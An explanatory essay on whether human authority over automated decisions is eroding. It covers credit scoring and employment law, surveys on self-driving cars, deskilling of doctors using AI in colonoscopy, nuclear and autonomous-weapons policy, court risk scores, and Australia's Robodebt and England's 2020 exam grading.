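The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, gave her a low score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that it only supplied scores and its customers made the decisions.

On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score could itself be an automated decision, if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had observed that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges were also concerned that if only the bank's action counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

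The ruling brings the legal definition of a decision closer to Aghion and Tirole's real authority than to formal authority. A bank can't take SCHUFA's scoring outside Article 22 by having an officer approve each refusal if the officer nearly always follows the score. The judges did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the article to apply. A refusal rate of 99% below a certain score would presumably qualify, but 60% might not.

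In a 2026 case, the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 because its software had deactivated drivers' accounts automatically, without a human reviewer. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, suspected fraud or low customer ratings led to temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

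CNIL, the French regulator that had received the original complaint, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention" in its notice *Automated decisions* (2026). Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said that a person should have reviewed the decisions first, in remarks quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). She stated the human-authority norm plainly and did not argue that the software had judged the drivers wrongly.

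The fine was the second largest issued under the GDPR (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). A regulator imposed it, not a court, and Uber has appealed. Uber considers the amount disproportionate and says people now take part in these decisions (Hennis, 2026, *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*). The case therefore doesn't test how much human involvement is enough.

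Enforcement was also slow. The complaint reached the French regulator in 2020, concerned events between 2018 and 2022, and led to a decision on this point only in August 2026. In that time, a company could build its whole business around an unlawful practice, and its staff and drivers could come to see the practice as normal. The authority says Uber has since stopped the violations, so even late enforcement can reverse a delegation.

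### Making employers show their review

California's new law addresses automated warnings and dismissals, a problem that Amazon's warehouses made well known. In 2018 a lawyer for the company wrote that its productivity system generated both "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that the system fired people and said that supervisors could override it. By the company's own figures, it had dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in about a year at one Baltimore warehouse, which employed about 2,500 people.

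California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, according to SmarterArticles, employers in the state may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate its output with other information, such as personnel records, peer reviews or witness interviews. Employers may not use output that the reviewer can't corroborate. If they use the output, they must give the worker a notice explaining the system's role.

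A supervisor who only checks that the scanner recorded 40 idle minutes would not meet this standard. One who talks to the worker might discover that a conveyor belt had stopped. But a supervisor asked to corroborate the machine's score is steered towards evidence that supports it, and a busy one may stop looking after finding some. An employer might also avoid the duty altogether by claiming that the score was only one of several considerations, and so not the primary one.

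The penalties are small, at up to $500 per violation, and workers cannot sue under the Act. If each of those 300 dismissals in Baltimore had broken such a law once, Amazon would have had to pay at most $150,000. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill that would also have required employers to tell workers in advance which systems they used, whereas SB 947 requires a notice only afterwards.

Colorado's rules deal more directly with an employer who plays down the score's influence. The state's attorney general adopted them on 19 November 2026 for a law that takes effect in January 2027. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the central provision. If a system ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person, and the employer sees the result before or during the decision, it is "presumed to Materially Influence" that decision.

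An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial other information and had enough time, expertise and authority to do so. In one example in the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it by showing records of the review. A manager who simply hires the top name on the list cannot rebut the presumption.

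American bank regulators created a system in which a loan officer had to explain why she departed from a score. Colorado reverses that burden by requiring an employer to show that the person who agreed with a score had reasons of their own. The rules count a decision that contradicts the system as evidence of real review. Hennis similarly suggests that reviewers should depart from the system "often enough to prove the route is real".

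A record of overrides can mislead. Someone reviewing a very accurate system will rarely have a good reason to disagree with it, and an employer who wants a better record could encourage a few pointless overrides. A manager's notes from an interview with the candidate, including what the candidate said, would be more informative and harder to fake.

The rules would also make some of the savings from automation harder to keep. Suppose a recruiter has 300 applications. Reading each for five minutes would take 25 hours, but reading only the 20 that a program ranks highest would take an hour and 40 minutes. The program saves time because nobody reads the other 280, and the employer would have trouble showing that anyone had reviewed more than the ranking for those applicants.

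Rejected applicants can ask for a human review, which the employer must finish within 45 days and without help from AI. Staney, who writes for recruiters, cautions that the rules are not yet final and that the presumption only determines whether the law covers a tool, not whether anyone discriminated. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a court order has paused enforcement while a judge considers a challenge from xAI.

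Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the European Data Protection Board has chosen automated recruitment for its joint enforcement work in 2027.

### Creep, or its ratification

Legislators debated and voted for every law in the table, so none of these changes was creeping normalization in itself. The British change turned a ban into a permission in a single step, and its critics said so while Parliament could still have rejected it.

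The table also makes the trend look smoother than it was. It starts with a French law and ends with a British one, but British courts never had the French rule on personality profiles, and that rule survived a major revision of the French law in 2018. No country moved through all six rows. Since 2023, the SCHUFA ruling, the Uber fine, and measures in California and Colorado have gone against this trend, mainly in lending and employment.

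Softening a law can still formalize a change that had gradually taken hold in practice, much as Anthropic changed its default after many users had stopped approving actions one by one. There is some evidence of such a change in Britain. Before the 2025 Act, a House of Lords committee found that people who use advanced technology in the justice system often fail to engage meaningfully with its output, according to SCL's *Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on new technologies*.

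Under the Act, a reviewer who never engages is still not meaningfully involved, but the legal consequences have changed. Under the old law, a company whose reviewers had stopped reviewing was making unlawful decisions unless an exception applied. Since February 2026, most such decisions are lawful if the company provides the safeguards, so it takes much less legal risk when its reviewers stop reviewing.

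This doesn't prove that practice caused the reform. The old exceptions already let lenders automate many of their contracts, and the government had other reasons to want automation, especially economic growth. Showing that the reform ratified existing practice would require evidence that organisations were already making many automated decisions outside the exceptions, and that ministers or Parliament relied on this when they changed the rule.

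Creep is easier to suspect where the law's wording stayed the same. An official in 1978 might have read a whole file and consulted a computer printout, while an official today might open a score and click "confirm". Neither decision rests solely on a machine in the everyday sense, so a rule against sole reliance can stay in force for decades while the human's part shrinks to almost nothing. SCHUFA and Colorado's presumption are attempts to make the law respond to such changes.

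A government can also affirm the norm in general terms while loosening the law. When the British Prime Minister said on 30 November 2026 that humans must always retain control over AI, the law had already allowed machines to make most significant decisions alone for almost ten months. The two positions are compatible if control means setting the rules and being able to stop the system, but not if it means that a person decides each case.

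The Act also allows smaller steps. Article 22D lets a minister make regulations stating that certain cases do, or do not, involve a person meaningfully. Both Houses of Parliament have to approve these regulations, but they usually attract far less attention than a bill. One might provide that an officer who opens each file for at least a minute is meaningfully involved, and another, a few years later, might accept an officer who opens only a sample of the files.

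## Surveys, generations and the memory of human-made decisions

A regulation that lets officers open only a sample of the files would meet less resistance if few people remembered when officers read every file. That memory can fade because people who knew the old practice leave, or because those who stay get used to the new one. Surveys that repeat the same question over years can help separate these causes. The longest series here, on self-driving cars, shows that acceptance doesn't always rise.

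### The normal that each generation starts with

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly used the term "shifting baselines" for a problem in how biologists judge changes in fish stocks. He later generalized the idea in The Solutions Journal, writing that every generation measures change against the world and society it first saw, and commonly ignores the baselines of earlier generations. Suppose a fish stock halves every 25 years. Each generation of biologists sees half the fish disappear during its career, but after three generations 87.5% of the original stock has gone.

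Something similar could happen at the bank that exempted a tenth of its remaining reviews each year. An officer who joined after ten years would find people reviewing 35% of the loans. If that share then fell to 30%, the officer would see a small cut, although the bank would by then have stopped doing 70% of its original reviews.

How quickly a profession loses its memory of human-made decisions depends on its turnover. Suppose 5% of its members leave each year, newcomers replace them, and everyone is equally likely to leave. The share of original members remaining after n years is then 0.95^n, or about 60% after ten years, 36% after twenty and 13% after forty. If the longest-serving members always left first, none of the original group would remain after twenty years. Most professions probably fall between these two cases, because older people retire but many newcomers also quit. The 36%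 who remain after twenty years may also have disproportionate influence, since they are likely to hold the senior posts.

Lifts once had operators who took passengers to their floors. Few people now remember that role, and passengers who press a button hardly think of the machine as having taken over anyone's job. The disappearance of the role doesn't show how opinion changed. Passengers may have learned that automatic lifts were safe, or people who had never ridden with an operator may have gradually replaced those who had.

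### Baselines that move within a few years

Baselines can also shift in much less than a generation. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied 2.18 billion US Twitter posts from March 2014 to November 2016. They counted posts about the weather in each county and week, and compared that week's temperature with the county's average for the same week in 1981–1990.

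People posted more about the weather when it was unusual, but the increase was smaller if they had recently had the same kind of weather. After more than five years of unusual cold at the same time of year, another cold week no longer drew extra posts. People seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of the previous two to eight years, giving the most weight to the most recent years.

Moore and colleagues then measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped commenting on the temperatures. People apparently still minded the weather as much as before, even though they no longer found it remarkable.

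If bank customers behave the same way, complaints about automated refusals could stop even though customers dislike them as much as ever. The bank's baseline could also shift while most of the original staff were still there, since 66% of them would remain after eight years at 5% annual turnover. The analogy is limited because nobody chooses the weather or has to justify it. The study also compared counties instead of following individuals, so it can't show exactly whose expectations changed.

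### New opinions or new people

Suppose that 20% of a bank's officers think a program should decide loans alone, and that twenty years later 49% do. The change has two parts:

change = s × (stayers now − stayers then) + (1 − s) × (newcomers now − leavers then)

Here s is the share of officers who stayed, and the other terms are the percentages in each group who favour the program. If s is 36%, support among the stayers rises from 20% to 30%, and newcomers with 60% support replace leavers with 20%, then the stayers add 3.6 percentage points to overall support and the replacement of leavers by newcomers adds 25.6. Almost nine-tenths of the rise would have happened even if no one had changed their mind.

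Even this wouldn't prove that the norm of human authority had weakened without anyone noticing. The newcomers might have heard good arguments for the program during their training, or the bank might have preferred to hire people who liked it.

A single survey can't show which process is at work. In AAA's first survey on self-driving cars, which Automotive Fleet's *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reports, 82% of baby boomers were afraid to ride in one, compared with 69% of younger generations. AAA is the American motoring association. Three kinds of influence could lie behind figures like these:

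- Age. If people become more cautious as they get older, today's young drivers will be just as afraid at 65.
- Generation. If people keep the attitudes they grew up with, fear will decline as younger generations replace older ones.
- Period. A widely reported crash might frighten everyone that year, but a single survey has no other year to compare with.

Repeating the survey lets researchers follow people born in the same years as they get older. But it can't fully separate the effects of age, birth year and survey year, because a person's birth year and the survey year together fix their age. Researchers have to add an assumption, such as that ageing has little effect on the opinion being surveyed after 40.

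### Ten years of questions about self-driving cars

AAA has kept asking American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car.

| Year | Afraid |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 75% |
| 2017 | 78% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | About 60% |

The 2017 figure comes from Fortune (2017), the 2022 to 2024 figures from Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*, and the latest from Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*. *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* reported a one-year rise in fear from 63% to 71% during the years missing from the table and linked it to recent accidents.

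Whether acceptance of self-driving cars has grown depends on the starting year. Fear of them was about 15 points lower in 2025 than in 2016, but about 5 points higher than in 2022. Generational change can't explain the 13-point jump between 2022 and 2023. If new drivers replaced 2% of existing ones in a year, the total could move by two points at most. Unless the samples differed greatly, many people must have changed their minds. AAA pointed to well-publicised incidents involving the cars.

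In AAA's surveys, the share of drivers who would trust a self-driving car rose from 9% to 13% in 2025, Puma reports, but interest in developing such cars had fallen from 18% in 2022 to 13%. In the 2025 survey, 74% of drivers had heard of robotaxis and 53% said they wouldn't hail one, according to F&I Magazine. That majority was smaller among millennials and Generation X.

AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports surveys of about 2,000 drivers a year, who answered the same questions after watching a video about the levels of automation. Trust grew in systems that steer and control speed while the driver stays in charge, and concerns about them declined. But trust in fully self-driving cars fell, as did comfort with riding in a fully automated taxi, bus or private car. Comfort with fully automated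 trains and subways, however, rose.

Drivers have thus come to accept the kind of automation that most newer cars already contain, as creeping normalization would predict, but so far they have not accepted the next step. AAA reported as early as 2016 that drivers trusted partial automation much more after using it, though people who choose such cars may be more trusting to begin with.

Younger drivers in the Foundation's surveys leaned towards the highest levels of automation, while those aged 60 and over tended to prefer partial automation. Overall comfort with robotaxis nevertheless fell. If the age gap were generational, comfort should have risen slowly as younger drivers replaced older ones, so something else must have outweighed any such effect. The Foundation suspects news coverage of robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses or through active police scenes.

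It could also compare the answers of the same 316 drivers in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. The published figures imply that about 35% of them preferred less automation the second time, 23% preferred more, and 42% hadn't changed. These drivers don't represent all American drivers, and many of the changes could be noise. Also, anyone who first chose the highest level of automation could only stay there or move down.

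Neither survey series included a question about who ought to drive. Malfunction was the most common concern in the Foundation's surveys, and a person who fears self-driving cars for that reason may gladly use one that works. If fear fell because the cars had become safer, the change would reflect justified learning rather than the erosion of a norm.

The newest surveys suggest that attitudes may be shifting again. Broderick's *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (October 2026) reports that Americans may be warming to the cars, though many aren't ready to hand over the driving completely. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that in Los Angeles County, where robotaxis already operate, only 5% of 1,280 residents surveyed between February and May had recently used one, and most doubted their safety.

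YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found in 2026 that Americans' impression of Waymo, the largest US robotaxi service, had worsened while more of them were considering using it. If this lasts, people will be adopting the service before they approve of it, as the erosion account predicts. But people also often use convenient companies they don't much like.

Britons are the most wary of the eight nationalities in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. According to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*, most Londoners are uncomfortable too, but they tend to believe the cars will one day be as safe as those with human drivers. Many may therefore expect to become more comfortable with them.

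### Doctors who had worked with AI

People who remember how to make a decision themselves can judge how well a machine makes it. Airline pilots in a simulator kept most of their hand-flying skill despite years of automation, but a Polish study suggested that doctors can lose some of their own skills within months.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

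In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. That is 60 fewer patients per 1,000, although the true fall could plausibly be from 16 to 105. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The AI may have caused only some of this decline, or none of it. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. Busier doctors might have looked less carefully with or without AI. The patients examined before and after the AI was introduced also differed, though Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before. The clinical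 AI researcher Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill this way.

The Polish figures also show a shifting baseline. Before AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of examinations without AI and 25.3% with it, so the rate with AI was higher than the unaided rate in the same months but no better than the original rate. Budzyń and colleagues point out that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered.

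Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
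| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was that the less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI. Neither group clearly gained or lost skill after it was removed, though some of the less experienced doctors did so few examinations in the last period that the study could have missed a modest effect. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect wears off when the AI is removed for good. If so, the problem would be closer to complacency than to lost skill.

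This explanation doesn't fit every result. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a hospital equipped half of its examination rooms with AI for three years, and detection in the other rooms did not decline. But all the patients attended one centre, and the research team included developers of the AI system, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes.

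### Skills worth losing, and skills nobody learned

Many forgotten skills, such as operating a lift, were not worth keeping. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a version of this argument in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and can pay more attention to the rest. A doctor who spends less effort scanning for growths might inspect more of the bowel or think harder about what to do next. The letter compares this shift with the use of calculators and autopilot, and says it becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the automation is missing, faulty or misleading.

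How much ability that requires depends on how the machine fails. When a lift breaks down, it stops, and the passengers know they need an engineer. But an AI that misses an adenoma gives no sign of having failed, so someone has to be able to find the growth without it.

Trainees are the hardest case for this argument. In another letter on the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite evidence that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when AI helps them. They worry that trainees who wait for the AI's markings may never learn to search for themselves, and they propose regular sessions with the AI switched off. In a reply printed with the letter from van de Sande and colleagues, the Polish team agreed that the question matters but said evidence remains scarce.

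None of the three colonoscopy studies included complete beginners. Even the less experienced Norwegians had each done at least 100 examinations before the trial. A before-and-after comparison also can't show whether doctors who trained with AI from the first day failed to develop a skill, because they have no earlier record of working without AI.

Turnover could then lower a hospital's unaided performance even if no doctor got worse. Suppose doctors who trained without AI find adenomas in 28% of unaided examinations, and those who trained with it find them in 20%. At 5% annual turnover, the hospital's average would fall to about 23% after twenty years. Comparing each doctor with their own past results would not reveal this decline, so the hospital would also have to compare its new doctors with the ones they replaced.

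## Decisions that people have refused to hand over for decades

Doctors, pilots and loan officers have all handed part of their judgment to machines, but delegation has not spread to every decision that a machine can make. No government is known to let a computer launch a nuclear weapon on its own, and American judges still sentence defendants themselves, though fairly simple programs could have done either job decades ago. Governments have also handed decisions to a program and then taken them back, as Australia did with welfare debts and England with exam grades.

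### Nuclear launch

On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement was not a treaty, and it gave neither country a way to check the other's compliance. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment to keep people involved in every action "critical to informing and executing" such a decision.

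The word "informing" matters a great deal because an American president might have about ten minutes to respond to a reported missile attack and would depend on warning systems and advisers for the facts. If a program identified the attack and recommended a response, the president would keep formal authority over the launch, but the program would have much of the effective authority.

The best-known case of a person overruling a nuclear warning system happened at this earlier stage. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were incoming. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more missiles and correctly reported a false alarm. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, so a rule requiring a human only for the launch decision would have allowed a program to replace him.

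The Soviet Union came closest to automating a nuclear launch. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in the 1980s, looked for signs of a nuclear attack. If it lost contact with the country's leaders, it passed the power to launch to officers in a bunker. By most accounts, Soviet planners considered a version without the officers and rejected it.

American policy has changed since the Lima meeting. In October 2024, the Biden administration's rules on AI in national security barred agencies from using AI to remove people from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the memorandum behind those rules and its associated guidance. It said earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy". Its public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons,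 but it called for a classified annex.

The episode shows how a written limit can disappear as part of a larger package without anyone arguing against it. It doesn't show that anyone wants to automate a launch. In December 2024 Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders, and a presidential memorandum can't repeal that.

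Congress may replace the rescinded rules, which did not have the force of law, with a statute. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The bill would cover less than the rescinded rules because it leaves out the use of AI for nuclear targeting, which a separate bill would ban.

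People have kept the final decision since 1945, even as computers improved enormously. This is the clearest evidence against the claim that people always delegate more over time, although it is much weaker evidence about the warnings and advice that reach the person who decides.

### The Pentagon's undefined phrase

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Department of Defense has published two versions of its policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012 and 2023).

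| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The same |
| Targets that supervised defensive weapons may attack without a special senior review | Anything except people | "Materiel targets" |
| What those weapons may defend | Installations and vehicles with people in them | The same, including through a network from somewhere else, and also deployed vehicles and vessels with nobody on board |

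Most other autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. The 2012 version let those officials request a waiver of most requirements if there was an urgent military need, but they could not request one for the legal review.

Critics disagreed about what the first version meant. Human Rights Watch read it as a ban on lethal force by fully autonomous weapons and wanted the ban made permanent. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, read it as presuming that the United States would develop and use such weapons. Gubrud's reading was closer to the text, which allows such a weapon if the three officials approve it. A Pentagon official confirmed to Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

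Liang notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. An officer who approves every target exercises human judgment, and so does a commander who releases 50 drones over an area for the afternoon. The Pentagon could therefore move from the first practice to the second without changing the wording of its main requirement.

Officials sometimes describe the rule as stricter than it is. A Defense Department official told the news site NOTUS that "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). But the directive explicitly provides for weapons that select and engage targets while an operator supervises, which puts the operator on the loop rather than in it. Someone who heard only the official's statement might not notice if a weapon moved from one arrangement to the other.

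The 2023 changes loosened the review requirement in some ways and tightened it in others. Under the 2012 version, a defensive weapon could skip the senior review only if it protected people. Since 2023, it can also skip the review if it protects an empty drone boat. But the newer version requires the review for weapons that have both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and requires a new review when changes to an approved weapon take it outside what the officials approved. Comparing the altered weapon with the approved one, rather than with its previous software version, helps prevent small updates from adding up to a large change that no one reviewed.

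The rule on dual modes matters because, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can already run fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. Volokh's point about costs applies here, since the military has already paid for the capability and would only have to change the rule.

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. More than ten years passed between the first two versions. Officials could use annual reviews to catch practices that had drifted from the rule, or they could loosen the rule a little each year by comparing each text only with the previous one. The memorandum calls for "controllable" AI but doesn't mention human judgment. It defines "controllable" as the ability to monitor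 a system and take corrective action, so a person on the loop would be enough.

The Senate committee's bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add details such as a way to stop the weapon and a record of how it selected targets. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy. A version of the text (U.S. Senate, 2026) requires personnel to "consistently monitor" deployed weapons, which Bainbridge noted people do badly over long periods. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing the human role in decisions to use force into law.

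Companies have had less success setting limits. In early 2026, Anthropic refused a contract change that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Liang describes the Pentagon's response as unprecedented coercion. The June memorandum then directed agencies to make sure that no company could prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on.

Much of the current military use of AI may fall outside the directive, because the 2023 version excludes systems that are not weapons, and a program that suggests targets to people is arguably not a weapon. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation against Iran, or one every 86 seconds. If ten teams had shared the work equally, each would have had about 14 minutes per attack. The number of attacks doesn't show whether people used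 that time to review the targets carefully or just signed off on them.

The Pentagon is preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo sets deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Thirteen years of talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). They did not decide whether it would be binding. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

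This result is weak evidence about what most governments believe, because the convention works by consensus and any one of its 128 members can block an agreement. If each had an independent 99% chance of accepting a binding treaty, all 128 would accept it only 28% of the time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the members also have no common definition of the weapons they are discussing.

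ABC News reports that Pope Leo XIV and many advocacy groups want rules for AI weapons before they become too common to regulate easily. Activists say drones that can strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used.

### Whether air defence had already lowered the standard

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that the standard had been falling for decades before these talks began. They studied 28 air-defence systems, which detect and shoot down aircraft and missiles. As militaries automated more of this work, operators went from controlling each attack to supervising a machine. They argue that operators often can't exercise meaningful control because they don't fully understand how the system classifies targets, lack other information about the situation, or have too little time to question the system.

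In their view, this practice created a norm without any public debate. Militaries treated a small human role as normal and acceptable, and diplomats discussing future weapons rarely examined the ones already in service. If so, negotiators who want to preserve "human control" may be defending a standard that air-defence crews stopped meeting long ago.

On 23 March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and its operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software.

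The opposing view is that governments accepted these weapons openly because people are too slow to stop incoming missiles. A missile flying at 300 metres a second will arrive 67 seconds after it comes into view 20 kilometres away. In 1980 the US Navy openly began putting the Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots down such missiles, on its ships. The 2012 directive allowed supervised weapons to stop attacks that came too fast or in too great a number for people to handle, and it barred those weapons from selecting people as targets.

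The dates partly support Bode and Watts. The directive came 32 years after the first Phalanx, so for most of that time militaries used such weapons without this general policy. The 2023 changes somewhat widened the narrow purpose.

But the practice has not spread as freely as one would expect if the standard had fallen generally. After more than four decades of automatic defence against missiles, the American exemption still excludes people as targets, and around 100 governments want binding rules. The case that the standard has fallen also depends on how carefully people made these decisions before, and they were not always careful. In July 1943, human gunners on Allied ships near Sicily shot down more than 20 of their own side's transport aircraft. The evidence for a lower standard is good within air defence and much weaker for attacks on people.

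### Risk scores in the courtroom

Judges have had advice from software in sentencing for years, and they can ignore it. In 2013 a Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison for offences connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge had seen a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated Loomis as likely to reoffend. Loomis could not examine the program's formula, which its owner treated as a trade secret, and he argued that using the program was unfair.

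In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores at sentencing, but not to use them to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The report containing the score must also carry written warnings, including that the program's predictions are based on data about groups of offenders and that some studies suggest it may be biased against minorities.

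The ruling clearly protects the judge's formal authority but protects effective authority less well, because a judge swayed by a high score can nearly always find other reasons for the sentence in the defendant's criminal record. Loomis's judge said the sentence would have been the same without the score, but nobody can check whether that is true.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied judges in Virginia, who see a risk score before they sentence certain offenders. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were often lenient with young defendants rated high-risk, and they appeared to use the scores less over time.

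Stevenson found something similar in an earlier study of bail in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score. The judges changed their decisions at first but gradually returned to their old habits, which is the opposite of what creeping normalization predicts. In Spanish police stations and Catalan prisons, by contrast, staff agree with their programs about 95% of the time.

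The judges' resistance may not have been good for defendants or the public. The scores in Virginia did not clearly reduce reoffending, and Stevenson and Doleac attribute this partly to judges' discretion. However, a judge may have good reasons to be lenient to a 19-year-old. Many people think the young are less to blame for what they do, and a program that estimates only the risk of reoffending does not account for that.

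### Australia's automated debts

Staff at Australia's welfare agency used to investigate about 20,000 possible overpayments a year. From 2016 a program called Robodebt took over most of this work and sent as many as 20,000 notices a week. It compared the income people had reported to the agency every two weeks with the yearly income in their tax records, which it often divided evenly across the year.

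Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that income is A$1,000 a fortnight. The program would count A$1,000 as undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits, although the person had earned nothing in any of them. The person would then have to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old.

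In November 2019, the Australian government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded in court that it could not establish a debt this way. The scheme had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that government lawyers had warned about the problem before the scheme began.

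Robodebt shows that people still expected someone to check an accusation before the state acted on it. It is less clear that they objected to automation itself, because the debts were so often wrong, and a more accurate program might have survived. Australian law already allowed computer programs to make social security decisions. The royal commission did not recommend ending that, but called for clear rules on automation and a way for people to have decisions reviewed.

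### England's exam grades

When England cancelled its exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, worried that the estimates were too generous, so it used a statistical model to change them. The model relied mainly on each school's results in earlier years, adjusted for the strength of the current class.

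Suppose 10% of a school's maths students had usually got an A, and 30 students took maths in 2020. If the class was about as strong as earlier ones, the model would give an A to the top three. If the teachers thought six deserved one, the other three would lose it, and nothing in their own work could change that. For very small classes, the model kept the teachers' grades, which helped private schools, where such classes are more common.

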